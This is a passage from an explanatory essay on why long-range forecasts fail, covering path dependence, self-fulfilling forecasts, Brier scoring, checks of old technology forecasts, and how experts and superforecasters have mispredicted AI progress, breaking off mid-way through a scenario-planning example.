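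Stronger feedback makes the result more extreme. Suppose each new user asks three earlier users, chosen at random, and copies the majority. A technology with a 60% share then wins about 65% of new users, so its lead tends to grow, and eventually one technology has practically the whole market. Mixing can make the result more predictable. Arthur and colleagues describe regions in which new firms split off from existing ones. If the new firms always stay where they started, each region's share of the industry is as arbitrary as the share of red balls. If they have a fixed chance of moving to each of the other regions, the shares converge on a single pattern regardless of history.

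More than half of the world's railway track, for example, has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Engineers have usually favored a wider gauge, according to Puffert. But George Stephenson had used the narrower one on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the first modern railways. Builders of later lines adopted it so that their trains could run on connecting track.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute how often history can trap a market in a poor choice. They argue that if people can see that another technology would be better for everyone, its owner can sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later. Puffert replies that in most of the disputed cases people could not tell in time which technology would turn out better. Arthur (1989) finds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, however, that rational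 expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse. The dispute is mainly about efficiency, but forecasting is hard even when the competing technologies are equally good.

History is a weak test of these ideas because it happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by creating several copies of an online music market. Some of the 14,341 participants could see how often others in their copy had downloaded each song, and the rest could not. Seeing the downloads made the hits bigger and harder to predict. But the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. So path dependence mostly makes it hard to predict which of the reasonable candidates will win.

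### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. Shortened a little, the argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

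Few people would dispute the first premise in a century that had produced antibiotics and nuclear weapons. The second is easiest to see for a single discovery, because a forecaster who predicted its full content would already have made it. Popper argued more generally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

Popper's conclusion covers only developments that new knowledge could affect. He accepted that economists, for instance, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. People can also describe an invention before anyone knows how to make it. An engineer can project how a cheap fusion reactor would affect electricity prices without knowing whether anyone will ever build one.

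A stronger reply is that the rate of progress may be predictable even when the discoveries are not. Nobody in 1980 could have described all the manufacturing changes that would make solar modules cheaper, yet their cost fell by about 10% a year on average. Thousands of improvements contributed, and no single one mattered much. Popper's argument rules out knowing such improvements in advance, but forecasters can extend the trend without that knowledge.

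This reply doesn't help predict the date of a single breakthrough. Suppose major breakthroughs in some field occur at random, once every ten years on average. A forecaster can expect about 10 in the next century, give or take 3. But even if the forecaster knows the rate exactly, the wait for the next one has a 10% chance of being shorter than about 1 year and a 10% chance of being longer than 23.

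The rate may also change when researchers adopt a different approach. AI developers rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of these laws as a signal of medium robustness because it assumes that developers keep the current approach.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Reflexivity is the effect that a published statement about the future has on the future it describes. Moore's law is the classic case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later lowered the pace to every two years. The American semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as later calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy",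 because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the trend. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to keep pace had to invest enough to match them, and its suppliers had to have the next generation of machines ready on time.

Coordination around a shared roadmap probably made Moore's law steadier than it would otherwise have been, so the law's long record is weaker evidence that technologies follow smooth trends without such coordination. A shared target still can't produce improvements that are technically impossible, and companies would have ignored a roadmap that called for a hundredfold improvement every year.

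*Leading the Herd Astray* tested this more directly in an online music market by reversing the popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose health officials predict 40,000 cases of a disease if people change nothing. People become alarmed and get vaccinated, and only 10,000 fall ill. The low count doesn't refute the projection, but it doesn't confirm it either, since the disease might have been mild anyway. Judging the warning requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. But public forecasts don't always have much effect. Keyfitz mentions accurate forecasts of falling school attendance and rising numbers of pensioners that people disregarded.

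It may seem that no public forecast can be correct if people react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved otherwise for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did so for social events more generally. Their result is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote after a forecast of a tie, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% makes 0.4% of the voters switch to the opponent out of sympathy. If p is the published forecast, the actual vote is

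V(p) = 54 − 0.4 × (p − 50)

If a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will get 54% of the vote, voters react to it and the candidate gets 52.4%. The pollster can avoid this error by allowing for the reaction in advance and publishing 52.86%, which is then the share the candidate gets.

Such a forecast exists whenever V is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump. Both p and V(p) lie between 0% and 100%, so the vote can't be below the forecast at p = 0% or above it at p = 100%. Because V is continuous, the two must be equal at some p in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

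The proof fails if people react to a threshold. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when the forecast gives the candidate 50% or more, and the candidate gets 45%. If the forecast is below 50%, they vote and the candidate gets 55%. Any published forecast would therefore be wrong.

Even where a correct forecast exists, it may be hard to find. The forecaster has to know what would happen without a forecast, so the theorem doesn't solve the problems of chaos or unknown discoveries. The forecaster also has to know how people would react to figures that nobody has published. Trial and error may not work either. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points instead of 0.4, a pollster who kept publishing the latest result as the new forecast would miss by more each time. Several forecasts can also be correct at once, in which case the forecaster partly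 chooses the outcome. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, while a forecast that it will survive may keep it open.

AI forecasts have this problem over decades instead of weeks. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but they can also make regulation seem more urgent. To publish a date for some AI capability that stays accurate after people react to it, a forecaster would have to know how investors and governments will respond, and nobody currently does.

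### Parts that change one another

A company may ask different specialists to forecast technology, regulation, investment and demand. Each forecast may be sensible, but the company can't just add them up, because the effect of each factor can depend on the others. Suppose ten hospitals use an AI system for reading scans. If the system gets much better but regulators still restrict its use, the number rises to 15. If regulators relax the rules but the system stays mediocre, it also rises to 15. If both change, 200 hospitals might use it, rather than the 20 predicted by adding the two gains.

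Separate forecasts of several events also don't determine the probability that all of them will happen, which depends on how the events are related. Suppose a product will succeed only if four things happen, each with a probability of 70%. If they are independent, the chance of success is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If each makes the others more likely, it could be as high as 70%, and if some of them obstruct others, it could be zero.

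Feedback can speed up or slow down the growth of solar power. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, rising sales attract capital for new factories, and experience in those factories probably lowers costs again. But cheap panels can also lead one government to end its subsidies and another to protect its own manufacturers with tariffs. A specialist in any one of these subjects has to make assumptions about the others.

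Disagreements about AI's economic effects are often about such links. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects regulation, liability, infrastructure and public resistance to slow adoption however capable AI becomes. This camp can cite electricity, which took decades to raise measured productivity. The other camp expects very capable systems to help solve the problems of their own adoption. If so, the speed of adoption depends partly on capability, and the history of electricity is a poor base rate for AI adoption.

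Over short periods, a forecaster can often ignore these links. Brayshaw notes that a weather forecaster can treat ocean temperatures as fixed for a day or two, but not when forecasting the coming season. Similarly, next month's electricity demand depends little on laws that parliament has yet to debate. Over longer periods, more of the things the forecaster treated as fixed start to change. Interaction can also make a system steadier, as when high prices encourage new supply, which brings prices back down.

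### What stays predictable and what doesn't

The mechanisms affect some targets much more than others:

| Target | Predictability | Main reason | When this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregates, such as average climate | Fairly good | Many small, independent effects cancel | A common shock or strong feedback |
| Slow stocks, such as adults already alive | Fairly good | Little can change within the horizon | War, mass migration or a longer horizon |
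| Physical limits | Good as outer bounds | Nature does not react to forecasts | The limit may be far from the outcome |
| Winners among rival technologies or firms | Poor | Small early leads can grow | One rival is already far ahead |
| Dates of breakthroughs | Poor | The missing knowledge is unknown | Only routine engineering remains |
| Social effects | Poor | People react, and causes interact | The horizon is short and close precedents exist |

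Even an average over many events can be hard to forecast. The share of red balls in Pólya's urn is an average over thousands of draws, but at the start it could end up anywhere, because each draw influences the later ones. It becomes predictable only with time, as the standard deviation of the final share falls from 29 percentage points at the start to 5 once the urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. For the same reason, a forecaster who can't name the winner of a new market may be able to do so a few years later, when one product has a large lead.

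Stocks that change slowly, such as populations and buildings, are predictable because most of what will exist at the end of the forecast period already exists. Everyone who will be 40 in 2050 is alive today, and many of today's buildings and power plants will last until then. Forecasts of these stocks can still be noticeably wrong, as the UN's were for the number of people over 80.

Forecasters can know from a physical limit that a trend will not continue without knowing what will replace it. For example, the growth of solar and wind power will have to slow as their output approaches total energy demand, but forecasters can't use that limit to predict which company or storage technology will do well then.

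Among the signals that people use to forecast AI, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust, and specific dates and economic effects as weak. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict. Most advances in AI require computing power, but someone who could forecast it perfectly still wouldn't know what researchers will learn to do with it, or when.

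## How expert and crowd forecasts are scored, and how long-range ones have done

Many questions about technology have no price series to extrapolate, so researchers usually ask experts or practiced forecasters for probabilities and combine the answers. Judging these forecasts requires a scoring rule, questions with indisputable outcomes and, for long-range forecasts, a wait of at least ten years.

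### The Brier score and calibration

The most common rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average this over a forecaster's questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some studies add up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no", which doubles the scores on yes-or-no questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses this version, in which the worst score is 2 and always answering 50% scores 0.5, so scores from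 different studies may not be comparable as printed.

Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects to score 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30. If the rule used the plain error instead of its square, exaggerating to 100% would improve the expected score from 0.42 to 0.30. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a project in which experts forecast 166 geopolitical events and knew in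 advance that organizers would use Brier scores, which gave them a reason to report what they believed.

A good score requires calibration, but calibration isn't enough. Here are three invented forecasters who each answer 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes":

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 |
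| Skilled | 90% for 50, 10% for 50 | 45 of 50, 5 of 50 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 90% for 50, 10% for 50 | 35 of 50, 15 of 50 | 0.25 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but never separates likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident forecaster does separate them, but scores no better because the stated probabilities are too extreme. The same judgments would have scored 0.21 with probabilities of 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%.

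### Scoring a forecast about mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists about AI each month. In August and September 2025, 277 of these experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said about 81% or more, and a quarter said about 30% or less.

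In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). TechSpot reported that two months earlier OpenAI had released a Lean proof for another of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Up to 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

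If the 2040 question resolves as "yes", the scores will be:

| Forecast for 2040 | Position on the panel | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Start of the top tenth | 0.0025 |
| 81% | Start of the top quarter | 0.036 |
| 60% | Median | 0.16 |
| 30% | End of the bottom quarter | 0.49 |
| 10% | End of the bottom tenth | 0.81 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts a proof only if the Clay Institute credibly reports it as a solution; otherwise the answer is "No". The solution must be found by AI or by people who testify to substantial help from it. For that help to count, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that it "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

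Clay recognizes a solution only after the solver publishes it in a qualifying outlet, at least two years pass, and mathematicians generally accept it. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI. These rules will probably make no difference by 2040, but a proof from late 2026 cannot meet the two-year condition by the end of 2027. The 2027 question will therefore resolve as "No" despite the proof if FRI waits for formal recognition, but it could resolve as "Yes" if FRI accepts an earlier statement from Clay. An expert who said 10% would score 0.01 if the answer is "No" and 0.81 if it is "Yes".

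Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and a coauthor of the LEAP paper, noticed this in advance. LEAP's superforecasters earned the title with very accurate forecasts in earlier geopolitical tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and explains that the two-year rule made the first date almost impossible. The 2% may earn a nearly perfect score even though AI solved the mathematics in time. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027, which Todd calls "woefully off". That is fair as a judgment of how well Todd foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, but under the strict reading of LEAP's terms the 7% would earn a nearly perfect score of 0.005.

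The panel's written reasons suggest that some of the gap between 30% and 81% came from the question's wording. Experts with low forecasts often cited the two-year rule and took "substantially assist" to mean help that was essential to the proof. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speedup of human work. The two groups also disagreed about mathematics and AI. The optimists pointed to a statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems, while many pessimists doubted that current AI systems could produce new concepts.

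Even when a question is perfectly worded, one outcome is limited evidence of a forecaster's skill. A reader who had trusted an 81% forecaster and a 30% forecaster equally should now favor the first by 73% to 27%, because the first gave the actual outcome 2.7 times the probability. This is moderate evidence and doesn't refute the 30% forecast. Someone who gives 81% to every proposed AI breakthrough would also have scored 0.036 here. The second solved problem adds little evidence, because the same rapid improvement in AI led to both solutions.

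Even 20 questions are too few to test calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 unrelated events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen. Measuring the true frequency to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 such events. Few people have made that many long-range forecasts on unrelated subjects, and fewer have lived long enough for those forecasts to be scored.

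### Old forecasts, checked decades later

Researchers can avoid the wait by checking old forecasts. The most famous set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge them for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

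The judges passed about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts. About 80% passed in computing and communications, and below about 50% in every other field. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as the pervasive use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that the computing forecasts did well because costs were already falling steadily, and capabilities rising, in 1967. If so, Kahn and Wiener succeeded mostly where they could extend a trend.

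Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, and supports the reading with a second list in the book, of items they called less likely. They offered even-money bets on those items, "give or take a factor of five", which allows for probabilities of up to 83%, so the items on the main list should have been above 83%. Had they given each item on the main list 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. But they also said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so how confident they were is open to dispute.

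Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test on forecasts that named a year for a technological event. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of that year, so an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to occur between 2007 and 2013. About 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones. Because the rule gives a 20-year forecast a 12-year window and a five-year forecast only three years, these figures understate the drop in accuracy.

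Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later, as Fye and colleagues also found, so adding a few years to every date wouldn't have corrected the errors. Of the nine attributes the study examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favorable result. It assesses 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, taken from 1990s publications that included a magazine article, a book by a defense analyst and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how true the statements were on a scale from 0 to 1, and four to ten of them rated each statement. The average was 0.76. Of the statements, 81% were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a promising line of research.

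The last figure is hard to interpret, because a technology can remain promising for decades without ever working. The 0.76 also needs qualification, because a statement was scored as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use by 2020. A technology that arrived in 2005 was therefore a full success. It would have been a failure under Fye and colleagues' rule, by which a forecast made in 1996 about 2020 succeeds only if the event comes between about 2013 and 2027. The gap between 76% and 14% is therefore partly due to counting any arrival by 2020 as a success, rather than only arrivals around 2020.

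Kott and Perconti also removed the caveats. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some line of research, they recorded a forecast that it would be available. The source then got full credit if the technology arrived and lost credit if it didn't, even if the research had never made the required progress. Some of the statements contradict one another. The novel had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while the defense analyst predicted that no ground or air platform would carry one.

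Nobody counted the important technologies that the publications failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation, because they think failing to predict a technology is no less serious than predicting one that never arrives. Their comparison between fields is more informative, because the same assessors used the same rule throughout. Statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while statements about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, the same pattern Albright found.

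### Why these studies teach so little

Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence in an article for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He mainly found that past forecasting exercises teach little of value, largely because the forecasters had not written their predictions to be checked. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check reliably. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

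Most of the forecasts also came without probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave every forecast a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. If they used only vague words such as "likely", readers can't tell how well calibrated they were.

A success rate means little without something to compare it with. Anyone can reach 100% by making only safe predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A poll of educated people from the same period, or a simple extrapolation of past trends, would show how hard the questions were, but most studies have neither. For yes-or-no questions, a coin flip can serve as the baseline. Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 study of mental health care in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur within 30 years and nine would not. They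 were right about 13 of the 18. Flipping coins would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill.

A forecast of a date has no such natural baseline. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites Fye and colleagues' conclusion that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess. The success rate of a random guess depends on the range of years it is drawn from, and Muehlhauser did not find Fye and colleagues' model of guessing convincing.

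Few of the original forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since they rarely expected anyone to check their forecasts, and they seldom competed with others on the same questions. So the studies can't show who forecasts well, or why. The 2013 study used unusually transparent methods, and Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from the same researchers. He found the follow-up's results hard to learn from, for some of the reasons above.

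### Tetlock's experts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions in advance. Starting in the 1980s, he asked political experts to assign probabilities to sets of outcomes that covered every possibility, such as a country's defense spending rising, falling or staying about the same as a share of its budget. Random guessing, which Tetlock likened to a "dart-throwing chimp", would be right a third of the time on such a question, and this gave him a baseline.

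The expert forecasts Tetlock collected had horizons of 1 to 25 years, but hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the main results in 2005. "Long-term" in those results mostly means three to five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline in accuracy than Tetlock later suggested when he wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney points out that the experts were still significantly better than chance. People often cite Tetlock's phrase as evidence that nobody can forecast further ahead. His better-known Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, provides even less evidence about long horizons, since most of its questions ran for one to six months.

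In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They deliberately chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a good chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting which borders would shift. Expertise can therefore help with forecasts decades ahead, at least on some subjects.

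The raw scores look good because the questions were about rare changes. If only 2% of borders shift, someone who gives every shift a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.02 without knowing anything about politics. The comparison between specialists and generalists avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions. But it covers only two slow-moving political subjects, so it gives little reason to expect the same result for specialists in a fast-moving technology.

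### What forecasters expected of AI

AI milestones have arrived sooner than most forecasters expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

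These forecasters overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not cautious about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

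Researchers in the field also underestimated AI. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences, according to its *FAQ*. The December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium type, which Todd reports as about 2054, was 28 years too late.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon on FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems on which Todd's own forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey with a horizon of about one year. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, and somewhat low on a test of computer use. In LEAP's 2025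 survey, the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more, a level AI passed in 2026.

In October 2026 Todd compared these and other forecasts with about 18 months of progress:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% in 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
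| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
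| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months took 6 to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, so the table is not a random sample. Its rows are also not independent. When AI improves faster than expected, scores on mathematics and programming tests rise together, and revenue tends to follow, so one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could produce all the misses. Even so, the misses on capabilities are large and all in the same direction. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

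Forecasters deserve limited credit for being right about GDP and employment. Large economies rarely change much in 18 months, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted no large effect. Still, the result shows that people can be badly wrong about what AI can do and right about its economic effects over the same period.

Despite the surprises, forecasters still do not expect every milestone soon. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel polled in April and May forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These forecasts are conditional on the milestone coming this century. Someone who gives it a 70% chance of coming this century, and names 2050 as the midpoint if it does, gives it only a 35% chance of coming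 by 2050.

These dates may be too late, as so many earlier forecasts were. But those misses were mostly about tests and problems with checkable answers. This milestone covers every occupation, so a single one that AI can't master would delay it. The record on mathematics is a reason to give earlier dates more weight, but it doesn't show how much earlier the forecasts should be.

### How wording moves dates by decades

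In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The first means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second means that they can do the same for every occupation. For both, the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so the 69-year gap shouldn't reflect the time needed for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues give as part of the explanation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do nearly every occupation. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording, perhaps because "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that would be hard to automate.

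Researchers can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it will happen by a given year. The two forms should lead to the same date, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing shifts estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Estimates also changed between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

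The published date also depends on choices the analysts make. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fit a curve to these before combining all the curves. If a researcher gives a milestone a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50, the date at which the chance reaches 50% lies beyond all three answers. That date is 80 years away if the chance keeps rising at the rate between the last two answers, but 97 years away if the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, set to match the 30% answer.

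The same event can count under one question's wording but not under another's. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may not count for Metaculus even if it counts for LEAP.

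Readers can also mistake what a panel was estimating. LEAP asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses the best human workers by that year, as the best match for events. The average answer was 23%, which LEAP's summary reports as the chance the average expert gives the scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this misreports the result. The objection is sound, because an expected share of votes is not a probability. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also certain that the scenario will not happen.

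### Whether short-range skill carries over

If people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over thirty, a decision-maker could find them quickly and trust their long-range views. FRI tested part of this idea with the 2022 tournament, by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

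The better short-range forecasters disagree with one another about these risks, so a decision-maker can't settle the dispute by siding with them. Short-range skill may still help over long horizons, but testing this requires the long-range outcomes, which nobody will know for decades.

On the tournament's short-range questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

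AI systems are now competitive at short-range forecasting. In 2026 FRI announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its test of forecasting skill. One of them breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, had objected to earlier claims of parity because the questions resolved by then were mostly short-range and rich in data, and the longer-range ones were still pending. That objection applies to human forecasters too, since most of their record comes from questions that resolved within months.

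The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. FRI can then compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight.

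## How scenarios are built and what they can claim

Most scenarios come without a probability, so researchers can't score them the way they score forecasts. A reader has to judge a scenario by how its writers built it and by what they claim for it.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Herman Kahn, coauthor of the 1967 list of 100 innovations, began writing scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military. His first subject was nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had fought one, so he had no base rate and instead worked out in detail how one might begin and what would follow. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins class this as "genius forecasting" because it depended on one person's judgment and had no formal procedure. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel founded a separate school, *la prospective*.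 Michel Godet later wrote software for it.

The best-known scenarios come from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work in the early 1970s. According to his two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*, Shell's planners noticed that some large producers, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more from oil than they could usefully spend, and so would have little reason to keep pumping more. Demand was still rising fast, so the planners expected a sharp price rise by about 1975. They also wrote out what would have to happen for oil to stay cheap, and called the result the "three-miracle" scenario.

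Shell's planners therefore anticipated the shortage and its underlying cause. They did not foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 or the embargo that set off the price rise. Wack was also writing twelve years later about his own team's success, which is a reason not to treat his account as a neutral test of the method.

### The matrix method, step by step

Bishop and colleagues credit Wack with the technique that most consultants now use, a matrix of two uncertainties that yields four stories. Later books by Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden made it popular. Bishop and colleagues complain that the matrix has become so dominant that most practitioners don't know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques.

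Suppose a vocational college has to decide whether to double its programming courses by 2030. For that decision, the focal question is how many programmers local employers will want to hire in 2030. A vaguer question, such as "what is the future of AI?", would not help the college tell which facts matter.

Next, the planners list the driving forces that could change the answer and rate each one for importance and uncertainty. Here are some invented ratings from 1 to 5:

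| Driving force | Importance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI becomes able to replace programmers | 5 | 5 |
| How fast employers adopt it | 5 | 4 |
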